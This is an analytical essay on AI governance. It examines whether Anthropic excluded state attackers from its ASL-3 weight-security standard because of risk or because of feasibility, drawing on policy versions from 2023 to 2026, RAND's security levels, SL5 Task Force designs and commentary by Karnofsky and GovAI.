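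The change in the bottom row matters more for weight security. In 2025, Anthropic could answer a critic of the exclusion by pointing to CBRN-4, which would trigger protection against states as soon as a model helped them. Anthropic makes no such commitment for a model that crosses CB-2. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and share what it learns with policymakers. For the industry as a whole, it recommends stronger security, roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which covers many state attackers, but it says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. So the third premise of the 2024 argument, that a higher threshold would bring in protection against states, no longer holds.

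Anthropic explained the May revision only briefly, as a way to "better track the threat model of concern". The revision made the threshold harder to reach in one respect, because a model now has to replace scarce experts rather than just give significant help. It also made the threshold easier to reach in another, since the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. The new text is closer in one way to the 2025 definition of CBRN-4, as both depend on whether a model can close the gap between recent PhDs and the world's best specialists.

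The timing of the revision looks suspicious, because two weeks later Anthropic announced that a new model fell short of CB-2. Under the April wording, that model would probably have met the requirement of significant help. It is harder to tell whether it would have crossed the whole threshold, since a model may help a team develop a new weapon that is not far worse than COVID-19. But Anthropic did not need the revision to avoid an expensive upgrade of weight security, because neither version of CB-2 committed it to one.

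### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released the new model on June 9, 2026, as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use, and classifiers block its help with advanced biology and with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 runs without some of these safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Because the weights are the same, anyone who steals those of Fable 5 also has Mythos 5.

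Anthropic judged that the model does not cross CB-2, but called this "much less clear" than for earlier models. The model was too weak at open-ended thinking and at recovering from critical errors to replace most kinds of world-class expert, though Anthropic thought it might already be able to replace them in a few areas. Anthropic also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It wrote in the card's opening summary that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

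In 2024, Anthropic expected testing to confirm that a model would not meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm. Whether the June 2026 finding contradicts this depends on who counts as "well-resourced". A footnote in the policy gives the example of a program with "millions of dollars available" and the support of recent PhDs from top international universities. A rich terrorist organisation, which the ASL-3 Security Standard covers, could assemble such a team. Almost any state able to break into Anthropic with a novel attack chain could too, even if it has never had a weapons program, but the standard does not cover such a state.

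The finding is weaker evidence about the strongest weapons programs. If a state already employs several of the world's few hundred leading specialists, a model that partly replaces them may add little, as Anthropic originally assumed. The tests do not show whether this is so. In one trial, Anthropic used five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. In another exercise, six PhD biologists worked with language-model experts for 16 hours on a beneficial problem, to see whether they could match world-leading specialists. These groups resemble the team in the footnote much more than they resemble a national program with its own laboratories.

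A chemistry trial by Anthropic bears on the assumption that experts gain less than novices. Anthropic gave seven PhD chemists access to the model and had three others work with only the internet. It found that the model did better on scientific tasks when the user knew more. If that is right, knowing the field already is a poor reason to expect a small gain. But the trial was tiny, and a chemist who gets more out of the model may also need it less. Uplift is the difference between working with the model and working without it, so it can't be judged only from how well experts do with the model.

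According to the card, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. It was also unsure about CB-2, but treated the model as if it had not crossed that threshold. The 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to show that the model was sufficiently far below a threshold before treating it as below, and it's hard to see how a judgment that the company itself called much less clear could have met that test.

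Anthropic added safeguards without waiting for certainty. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict frontier biology research, and began setting up a program to give vetted users access to the model's full biological abilities. This is close to what the policy plans for a model that does cross CB-2, so the verdict made less practical difference than it might seem. But the new safeguards apply to people who use the model through Anthropic's services, and Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 controls for the weights.

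### The reason given in June 2026

Anthropic wrote that, even with these controls, a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting at the model's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It still judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low, though significantly uncertain and higher than for any earlier model. It said it did not currently assess that states were prioritizing such attempts, or that the risk of this kind of access was higher than for other models generally available on the market. It added that it was developing its protections against this threat.

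This is still an argument about risk, but it now relies mainly on states not trying very hard to steal the weights, which makes p small. The 2024 argument relied on states gaining little from a theft, which made q small.

A low p that depends on a state's priorities is less reliable than a low q that depends on the model's limits. If a model can't add to what a state weapons program already knows, that stays true until the developer trains a better model, and the developer can test whether it has changed. A state's priorities can change at any time, and the developer may not find out until afterwards. A state also has more reason to steal a model the more it can do for a weapons program. And Anthropic wrote that it did not assess that states were giving priority to such attempts, which could mean merely that it had seen no sign of this, rather than that it knew states were uninterested.

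The comparison with other models is a better argument than it may first seem, because a state that could just as easily steal an equally useful model from another company would gain little by stealing Anthropic's. But this requires the other models to be as good at biology as Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic compared how likely a state was to obtain the models. The comparison also uses a different baseline from CB-2. That threshold measures a model's help against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with what was on the market in 2026. If every developer compares its models with those currently on the market, all of their models can become more dangerous without any of them appearing to add risk.

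If low uplift is the only reason for excluding state attackers, the exclusion should be reconsidered when uplift grows. By Anthropic's own account, uplift had grown by June 2026, at least for the kind of team a capable state could assemble, but the exclusion had not changed. This does not prove that Anthropic kept the exclusion because of feasibility, since it may sincerely have thought an attempt unlikely. But the reason it gave in 2024 could no longer justify the exclusion on its own.

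Later releases make the original reason harder to maintain. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described a model no more capable overall than Fable 5. On September 1, however, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described the company's most capable model to that point, which was better at scientific reasoning and again came in two forms with different safeguards for biology. Whether Mythos 5 fell below the CB-2 threshold was already a close judgment in June, and a model that reasons better about science has a smaller margin.

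## Whether a developer can keep state attackers out

Anthropic accepted in June 2026 that a determined state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5. Whether better security would have changed this depends on how hard the state tries, and also on what people mean when they call protection infeasible. They may mean any of four things:

- Nobody knows a method that works.
- Methods exist, but a company can't carry them out alone, for instance because only a government can check staff thoroughly enough.
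- A company could do it, but not before its next model is ready.
- A company could do it in time, but only at a price it won't pay, whether in money or in slower research.

These claims call for different responses. Research may produce a missing method, a government can provide help that a company lacks, and a company short of time can delay the model. If the obstacle is the price, the company is really judging that the protection isn't worth its cost.

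The claim about time can stay true as long as nobody starts the work. Suppose it takes 18 months to move a model's weights onto an isolated network, and a company releases a new model every four months. At each release, the company can truthfully say that it could not have finished the move since the previous release. But if it had started at the first release, it would have finished before the sixth.

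### What RAND said about SL4 and SL5

RAND's 2024 report states, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." This does not settle whether a developer can keep state attackers out, because SL5 is the top of the scale and Anthropic's exclusion of state attackers starts one level lower, at SL4.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 in senior posts at companies that build the most advanced models and six government specialists in information security. It asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed in a single operation using each method of getting at the weights, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. The experts then saw provisional scores and debated them in workshops. The final scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average.

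RAND then used the scores to sort protective measures into levels, SL1 to SL5. It adjusted each level's list in further rounds with experts, so the lists reflect professional judgment. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed most about state attackers. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

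| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |
| Independent layers of security | Two | Four | Eight |
| People | A program against insider threats | Occasional integrity tests for employees; vetting of investors | Supervised access for everyone |
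| Suppliers | Hardware chosen with security in mind | Audited hardware on all devices | Only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Main obstacles | Experts differ on details | Lower productivity; possible changes to data centers; one immature technology | Missing products; years of work; probable need for help from national security agencies |

RAND doesn't call SL4 impossible, but it warns that developers would have to close off enough routes to the weights that people could check the remaining ones thoroughly, often by hand. This would require "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the lower levels do. Developers would also have to stop trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, which might mean setting up data centers differently.

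The immature technology is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area, so somebody who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. In mid-2024, RAND considered it achievable in the near term but not ready for production. The SL4 list includes it only "when available", so its absence didn't rule out SL4. RAND's summary of SL4 includes no date and no requirement for government help. It does call for security staff with experience of state attackers, who may be hard to hire.

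In its discussion of SL5, RAND considered it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against "a determined and capable state actor" with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. That phrase could also describe an SL4 attacker. But the measures RAND lists for SL4 go well beyond standard practice, so RAND's judgment doesn't show that those measures would fail.

Even for SL5, RAND left out any measure that would need novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. But some of the necessary products did not exist yet, and RAND expected that parts of the work might take years. "Currently not possible" therefore meant that reaching SL5 would require time and outside help, not that nobody knew a method.

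The difference between SL4 and SL5 matters because most state operations are not top priorities. RAND estimates that the leading countries can mount SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve SL5-class operations for a handful of targets. A developer at SL4 would have some protection against SL4-class operations. It might still be one of the handful, and a company with one of the world's most capable models has reason to expect that.

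### What ASL-3 took

Anthropic's work on ASL-3 gives some idea of the effort needed to reach roughly SL3. In May 2025, about 5% of its employees worked on security or related tasks.

Many of the controls Anthropic added for ASL-3 are ordinary good practice at careful companies. Employees' computers run only approved programs, changes to the most sensitive code need a cryptographic signature and sometimes an extra reviewer, and decoy systems help reveal intruders. To reduce the burden on its engineers, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, and it reported that the new rules for such changes did not slow development significantly.

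The company regarded its limits on outgoing data as more experimental. RAND put the size of the largest models' weights in the terabytes. Copying out two terabytes of weights takes about half an hour at a gigabyte per second, but 23 days at a megabyte per second. A customer's answer is usually a few kilobytes of text, so a limit can make theft very slow without slowing the product.

The experts RAND consulted had argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others expected them to be ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic's early experience gives the first group some support, because setting the limits forced the company to find out where data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intruders. But in May 2025 the limits were still too high to make undetected theft very difficult, though Anthropic expected to reach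 that point over time.

Anthropic also described the limits as preparation for possibly having to keep weights on isolated networks, so some of the ASL-3 work would be useful at higher levels. The staffing figure is a poor guide to how much effort SL4 would take, however, because Anthropic could reach ASL-3 largely by adding controls to the way its engineers already worked, whereas SL4 would require many of them to work differently.

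### Designs for SL5

The most detailed plan for stopping top-priority state operations comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the plan, though the task force does not claim that they endorse all of it. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

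*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The developer would train models and do research on a network with no connection to the outside world, and would keep the weights there in separate enclaves, each inside a single building. Computers in the enclaves would run only code that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing connection would prevent theft even if the other defences failed. Anyone who needed to move more data than the limit allows would have to carry it on encrypted drives.

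This would change how companies build models. Developers increasingly spread training over several sites, and the task force concedes that such training may be infeasible if people have to carry large amounts of data between sites by hand. Its one suggestion, which it calls speculative, is a form of training in which the sites exchange results once a day on physical drives.

Much of the plan depends on work that developers have to start years ahead. They would need buildings that meet the US government's specifications for rooms containing intelligence secrets, and AI chips that protect the weights even from the computer they sit in. Commercial chips already offer some confidential computing, but their makers don't design them to withstand physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so a company that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late to influence the chips on sale.

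The task force also doesn't know whether encrypted long-distance links between sites can withstand attacks by a state, or whether private background checks can ever be good enough. It thinks reliably detecting malicious material in training data will need research breakthroughs, though this matters more for sabotage than for theft. Engineers know how to build most of an SL5 system, but nobody can yet promise that all of it would work.

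Applying the plan to models that might help make biological weapons raises another difficulty. The task force mainly has in mind a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. But Anthropic sells access to its models, so their weights have to be on computers that answer requests from outside. RAND recognised this problem in 2024, when it called for more research into ways of serving customers under SL5.

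Two years later, RAND offered a partial solution. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed only to run trained models, with strict separation between components, one-way data links, and mathematical proofs that critical parts behave as intended. According to RAND, such SL5 facilities "can be implemented today using proven technologies".

This differs sharply from "currently not possible", but it applies to a narrow case. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping now, so its claim is about available components rather than a tested facility. A company that frequently updates a product for millions of customers could not simply move into one.

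A company that wants only SL4 can use some of the same technology without isolating its whole research operation. Anthropic, for example, has published a white paper on designing a system that uses confidential computing to protect customers' data and model weights while the model is running. Confidential computing is one of the measures RAND assigned to SL4, and companies had a wider choice of hardware for it in 2026 than in 2024.

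### What a company can't do alone

Private companies cannot give their employees government security clearances. The SL5 Task Force has designed the strongest substitute it thinks feasible, with five grades of vetting and monitoring. It accepts that developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws to go further. RAND also thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to complete the SL5 list.

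Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of getting developers to improve their security in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study. They drew on seven existing American systems for enforcing security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Of the four approaches, they rated only mandatory government standards as able to defend against states, and they expected these standards to impose the highest costs on industry. Under a voluntary alternative, the government could still give developers access to its security testers and staff vetting, but Mitch and colleagues expected this to help only in particular areas.

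Their comparison depends as much on incentives as on skill. A company that accepts slower research for the sake of security may lose customers to rivals that don't, but it might manage well if a law imposed the same burden on all of them. In that case, "we can't do it alone" means that the company could do it but would lose too much business by going first. Common rules would be the more obvious remedy for that problem, while new powers or government staff would solve a different one, that of a company lacking the legal power to run a background check.

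In the documents of this period, government support for security against state attackers was still at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, published a first public draft on AI data center security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary, the draft analyses the threats and challenges that will shape later guidelines. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, found that important defences against advanced state attackers remained underfunded. It recommended a standard that starts with current best practice and tightens in phases, along with research programs modelled on those of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

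### How far developers had got

AI companies don't publish their RAND security levels, so outsiders can only estimate them. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report that found that neither data centers nor AI companies were secure enough to prevent theft by states.

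If these estimates are roughly right, Anthropic could hardly have reached SL4 before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it had only just put its ASL-3 controls in place. "Not in time" was probably true of that release, but that is little evidence about releases a year or two later, because by then a company could have done much of the work if it had chosen to.

Anthropic has since reported its own progress in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals introduced with the 2026 policy. It intends the goals to be "ambitious, yet achievable". The public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers, which limits outsiders' ability to check Anthropic's assessments.

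In February 2026 Anthropic promised to begin one to three "moonshot" security projects by April. Its *Previous goals* (2026) lists the candidates. One was a small mock research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection, which would show how much such a setup reduces productivity. Others were a study of whether the company could use confidential computing throughout its research and development, a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs, and a trial in which even its own researchers would reach models only through a controlled interface.

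Anthropic chose the mock environment and a way to prove which set of weights produced a given answer. The second project guards against tampering, not theft. Several of the candidates Anthropic did not choose are close to what RAND lists for SL3 and SL4, and nothing in their descriptions suggests they were impossible to try. The company may have pursued them elsewhere.

In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) moved the deadline for the first phase of the mock environment from May 15 to September 30 so that the people involved could work on a broad set of improvements to existing security. It added that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. This judgment was about timing, and Anthropic had not yet finished its own study of the question.

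Anthropic reported that by October 19 it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had also listed the necessary controls and begun putting them into production. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, although it had given little attention to the physical protection included in the original goal.

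The October report is encouraging about isolated networks, but it doesn't say that Anthropic has reached SL4 or set a date for doing so. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of its broader list of improvements by July 1, 2027. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centers, since it is now building its own.

Anthropic also thinks that AI might be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 Task Force aims to have the strongest protection ready in 2028 or 2029. If both dates hold, the first models that most need protection from states will arrive at least a year before the strongest protection does, so the company's doubts in May are compatible with the task force's optimism.

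### Hopes and doubts about state-proof security

Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 report, is hopeful that developers can keep state attackers out. His *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach the top security level. The Effective Altruism Forum post also describes the problem as solvable if companies and governments work together, though it could take five years of research and enormous investment. People on this side generally accept that today's security would fail, but they think this is because developers haven't yet spent the time and money.

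Sceptics can point to severe breaches of organisations that spent heavily on security, among which RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. RAND also says that the public record probably understates what states can do, since many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the most advanced operations they knew of had never become public. A developer would therefore be defending itself partly against techniques it has never heard of. The SL5 designs use several independent layers, which are meant to ensure that one unknown technique is not enough to defeat them, but nobody outside government can easily test whether they would succeed.

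Another doubt is whether companies would accept the inconvenience of strong security. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview of current projects, reports that security teams at AI companies want stronger protection but try not to slow development. Someone who believes every part of the SL5 design would work can still expect companies to reject the inconvenient parts and settle for something weaker. Anthropic's decision to leave physical security for later fits this expectation, but its move from prototypes to production within months counts against it.

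The two sides are partly arguing about different standards of success. No one can guarantee that a state will never get in, and RAND's definition of SL5 does not require such a guarantee. If the standard is a lower chance of theft, much more is feasible. Suppose a state makes three independent attempts to steal a model's weights, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. If better security cuts the chance for each attempt to 10%, the overall chance falls to about 27%. That is still uncomfortably high for a dangerous model, but less than a third of what it was.

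The strongest argument that SL4 is infeasible, then, is that its measures could greatly reduce productivity. RAND described those measures without calling them impossible, and companies have had time since 2024 to begin them. Anthropic built its prototypes to find out how much productivity would be lost, at least with isolated networks, but its October update gives no figure. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the loss would ruin the company or is merely something it would prefer to avoid.

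## What Anthropic said about achievability from 2023 to 2026

In each major version of its policy, Anthropic has commented on what it could achieve. If it left state attackers out of the ASL-3 Security Standard because it could not stop them, its statements from 2023 and 2024 are the most likely to show this, since it decided which attackers to exclude in those years. In 2026 it wrote more frankly about what it could not do, but it was discussing stronger protections than ASL-3.

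### Making theft expensive for states

Under the first version of the policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, Anthropic would harden its security at ASL-3 so that non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal the weights and advanced attackers, such as states, "cannot steal them without significant expense". An appendix called for "some defense against state-level attackers".

This requirement was loose because Anthropic put no figure on "significant expense". An operation that cost $5 million would be expensive by most standards, but many states could afford it. A state could therefore have stolen the weights without Anthropic breaking its promise, as long as the theft was expensive enough. But the promise did cover states that targeted the company, which the 2024 version excluded.

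Anthropic already had a risk-based reason to require less protection against states, since it expected AI models to make non-state attackers more dangerous first. In a footnote, it set aside about ten groups with a state's resources or backing, and wrote that at higher safety levels it would consider how to avoid making those groups and states more destructive.

Anthropic also gave what it called an early guess about what a higher level, ASL-4, might involve. Theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if many of the company's employees and the model itself helped the thieves. Anthropic thought this might require rooms built to the standards of intelligence agencies, confidential computing and better security than the best-protected technology companies had. It expected to need new research and several years of planning.

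Under its written policy in 2023, Anthropic would delay a model rather than drop a required protection it could not provide. It committed to pausing whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to make them safe, and to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe.

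Anthropic's rule that it must stop work when it misses a requirement makes its motives harder to judge, because the rule gives it a strong incentive to write requirements it can meet. Anthropic described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two, so it had thought about how hard they would be to meet.

### "Achievable with sufficient investment"

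In May 2024, Anthropic described the aim of the ASL-3 work as preventing theft by non-state actors and misuse through its own products. It did not mention making theft expensive for states. It said ASL-3 would not be enough for a model that could help states or groups with substantial state backing, so it still tied the limit to what a model could do. Even the narrower aim of ASL-3 was demanding. Anthropic reported that about 8% of its employees were working on security or related matters, and that the new standard would change every part of their daily work.

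The second version of the policy, in October 2024, explicitly excluded targeted state attacks, reasoning that the model would add little to what those attackers could already do. In its list of changes, Anthropic wrote that it had "clarified" which attackers were in and out of scope. That description understates the change. If a state had targeted the company and stolen the weights at little expense, Anthropic would have failed its 2023 standard but not its 2024 one. The practical difference may have been small, because controls that stop criminals also make theft more expensive for states.

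The 2023 version required Anthropic only to make theft expensive for states, not to prevent it, so an inability to stop states does not easily explain the change. Anthropic may have dropped the requirement for a more practical reason: the new version required it to show that it had met the standard, and few people outside intelligence agencies know what such an operation costs. Anthropic itself gave only the reason about risk.

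Anthropic's clearest early statement about achievability is in the same document, just above the table that matches thresholds to safeguards. The company wrote that it had weighed the risks and benefits of developing frontier models, called the safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning," and said it would urge the whole industry to adopt them.

Anthropic probably meant only the safeguards in ASL-3, the one new standard it had specified. If so, it was not saying whether it could stop states. But the table also mentioned a future standard that was to prevent states from stealing models able to speed up AI research. If Anthropic meant to include that standard, it was claiming in October 2024 that it could protect weights against states given enough time and money, and infeasibility is very unlikely to have been its reason for excluding states.

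On either reading, Anthropic did not say that it was unable to defend against states. But it had evidently considered whether its safeguards were achievable before it published them. A company that does this may drop safeguards it can't achieve, and outsiders will see only the ones it kept.

Anthropic also wanted safeguards in proportion to a model's risks, so that it could protect people "without unnecessarily hindering progress" and save its strictest measures for the most dangerous models. This is closer to a cost-benefit limit than to a purely risk-based one. Anthropic may have thought both that states would gain little from a model at CBRN-3 and that keeping them out would be a far greater burden than so small a gain justified. In that case, the clause about risk would be true but would omit that burden.

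By October 2024, Anthropic knew how difficult the strongest protection would be. It had consulted RAND's researchers for its 2023 policy, and in the 2024 version it cited their published report, which judged SL5 impossible for the time being. Anthropic did not repeat that judgment. It therefore had a feasibility reason for excluding state attackers, but this does not show that it acted on that reason.

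In 2024 Anthropic suggested keeping the weights on a single-purpose, isolated network as an example of a stopgap that would be "faster or simpler to implement" than the full standard. It apparently thought it could do this if it was willing to give up some use of the weights. This is compatible with the doubts it expressed in May 2026 about isolated networks, because isolating one model is much easier than moving a company's research onto isolated networks.

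Anthropic also gave itself a broader exception than in 2023. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The exception depended on competitors' actions, so Anthropic still had to stop if it simply found a protection too hard.

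### The February 2026 split

When Anthropic explained its two revisions of 2025, it did not mention what it could achieve. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was largely about what the company could achieve.

In its announcement, Anthropic said it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". But it said the protections it had outlined for higher levels "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", and it quoted RAND's judgment on SL5 to show the scale of the problem.

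The quotation is not enough to support Anthropic's argument, because Anthropic described the security it would no longer commit to as closer to SL4, which RAND had not called impossible.

Anthropic gave two other reasons. The first was that its tests no longer gave clear results. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had also been inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now prioritized competition and growth. If Anthropic stopped work under these conditions, it would have only a weak case for asking others to stop too.

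Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but wrote that this "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. A developer can always make a standard achievable by weakening its definition, and outsiders may not notice. Anthropic instead withdrew its own commitment and left a demanding description of what safety would require, so readers can see the gap between what it commits to and what it says is needed. This is more candid, though it protects the weights no better than an easy definition would have.

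The new policy puts the company's plans in one column and its recommendations to the industry in another. For the security of weights, they compare as follows:

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends to all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that theft will not make individuals and fairly small teams much more dangerous; take precautions against opportunistic theft |
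| Help expert-backed teams make novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers; probably security near SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Carry out "moonshot" security research; log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats | Make the argument even for teams backed by leading states; probably security near SL4 |

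Anthropic said the strength of its SL4 recommendation should depend on the most capable plausible attackers who are not subject to a credible safety regime. If two countries both joined such a regime, their developers would not have to guard against theft by each other, so diplomacy would provide some of their security.

Anthropic also made an argument about collective action in the policy. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. This argument is separate from the claim that Anthropic can't do something, because it is a reason against pausing even if a pause would protect the weights.

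An appendix keeps part of the old rule. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model in the bottom row of the table, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match them, again delaying if necessary. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protection if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay development for this. If a rival reached SL4 at low cost, Anthropic would therefore be under some pressure to follow. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may also pause when the policy does not require it.

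Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic changed what it must do if it finds a protection unachievable. Under the first policy, it had to hold back the model until it had the protection. Under the third, it can go ahead without the protection in most circumstances, provided it publishes its assessment of the risk. Anthropic kept the separate recommendations in version 3.4.

### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an AI safety nonprofit, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) explains the change in more detail, and he says it gives his own view, not the company's.

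According to Karnofsky, people generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed programs once a model reached either CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would cross such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then unless Anthropic paused development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect was similar. It might, for example, have had to release its models only in very limited settings.

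So Karnofsky does think Anthropic could provide the protection by pausing. He thinks it should not, because some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity, and because the evidence of danger is too ambiguous for a pause to alarm governments into acting. His position is closest to the sense of "infeasible" in which a company could provide the protection but is unwilling to make the necessary sacrifice. Karnofsky would add that the sacrifice isn't justified on safety grounds either, since he expects that slowing down alone would probably be counterproductive.

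His argument is most convincing when applied to the most determined attackers. He writes that if the best-resourced states made the weights a top target, protecting them would take extreme measures that are incompatible, in the near term, with developing AI at high speed. He too quotes RAND on SL5. It is less clear that SL4 would also require something close to a pause.

Karnofsky also writes that, while Anthropic was working out how to prepare for ASL-4, he felt that its risk assessment was subject to "distortive pressures" under the old policy. If the company had declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone, which he thought could be extremely damaging to Anthropic and do the public little good. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the company's protections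 were on track to be strong enough. But he writes, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls", and adds that he had felt the pressure and wished it were not there.

His report of the pressure is credible because he was inside the company and the report is unflattering to Anthropic. But he was also arguing for a new policy, which gave him a reason to dwell on the old one's faults. His judgment that nobody gave in to the pressure deserves some weight but is less independent, since he had been advising on how the company carried out its policy.

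The pressure matters for ASL-3 because Anthropic's reason for excluding states depended on finding that each model fell below the ASL-4 thresholds. Anyone at the company who doubted that it could protect a model from states had a reason to hope for that finding, and people may judge a close case differently when one answer would halt their company's work. Doubts about feasibility could therefore affect a conclusion about risk without anyone intending it. Karnofsky's account suggests that this could have happened in the assessments, but he doesn't report a case in which it did. This effect also can't explain the October 2024 wording, because Anthropic had not yet written the thresholds.

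According to Karnofsky, Anthropic based its earlier goals on "abstract views of what risk mitigations would make risk low" rather than on a judgment of what was ambitious but achievable. He had thought that security against states would be out of reach if very powerful AI arrived soon, but he supported the goal anyway, hoping that agreeing on it would get people started and that somebody would eventually "figure something out".

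This favors the view that Anthropic drew its lines according to risk. If it was willing to adopt goals that one of the idea's originators thought unachievable on a short schedule, it had less need to limit ASL-3 to what was achievable. But Karnofsky also writes that he had expected companies to know what they could achieve and to push back on the rest. Such pushback is how feasibility could have shaped the 2024 standard. He does not say whether Anthropic pushed back on defending against states, and he may not have seen all of the drafting, since he began advising the company heavily only about a year after it adopted its first policy.

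Karnofsky comes closest to a claim about the feasibility of ASL-3 when he discusses Anthropic's own staff. Some people at the company believed the standard required stopping even skilled technical employees with authorized access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others believed it did not cover such employees, and he thinks the company probably meets this lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data. Anthropic adopted the lower standard in its May 2025 amendment and gave a reason based on risk. Karnofsky's remark shows that at least one senior person thought the higher standard impractical, but it concerns insiders, so it is little evidence about external attacks by states.

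For the new policy, Anthropic chose its goals partly by asking whether it could reach them. Karnofsky says his colleagues asked who would have to be involved for a goal to work, and whether those people thought it was doable. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal record than when trying for a world record. Choosing goals this way may well produce more security in practice. It also means outsiders can no longer infer anything about risk from a missing goal, because Anthropic may have left it out as too hard.

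### GovAI's assessment

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund assessed the change for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, though the views are their own. They conclude that Anthropic weakened its commitments on future security but left its existing protections unchanged. They equate SL4 with the old policy's ASL-4 Security Standard, which supports the point that RAND's verdict on SL5 was the wrong evidence for giving up that standard.

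They also describe a change in Anthropic's starting point. It used to begin with strong protections that it might relax if competitors did less, and it now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Both policies depend partly on competitors, so the old commitment was never as unconditional as many people thought. But if nobody acts, Anthropic is now left with ASL-3 rather than a promise to protect its most dangerous models from states.

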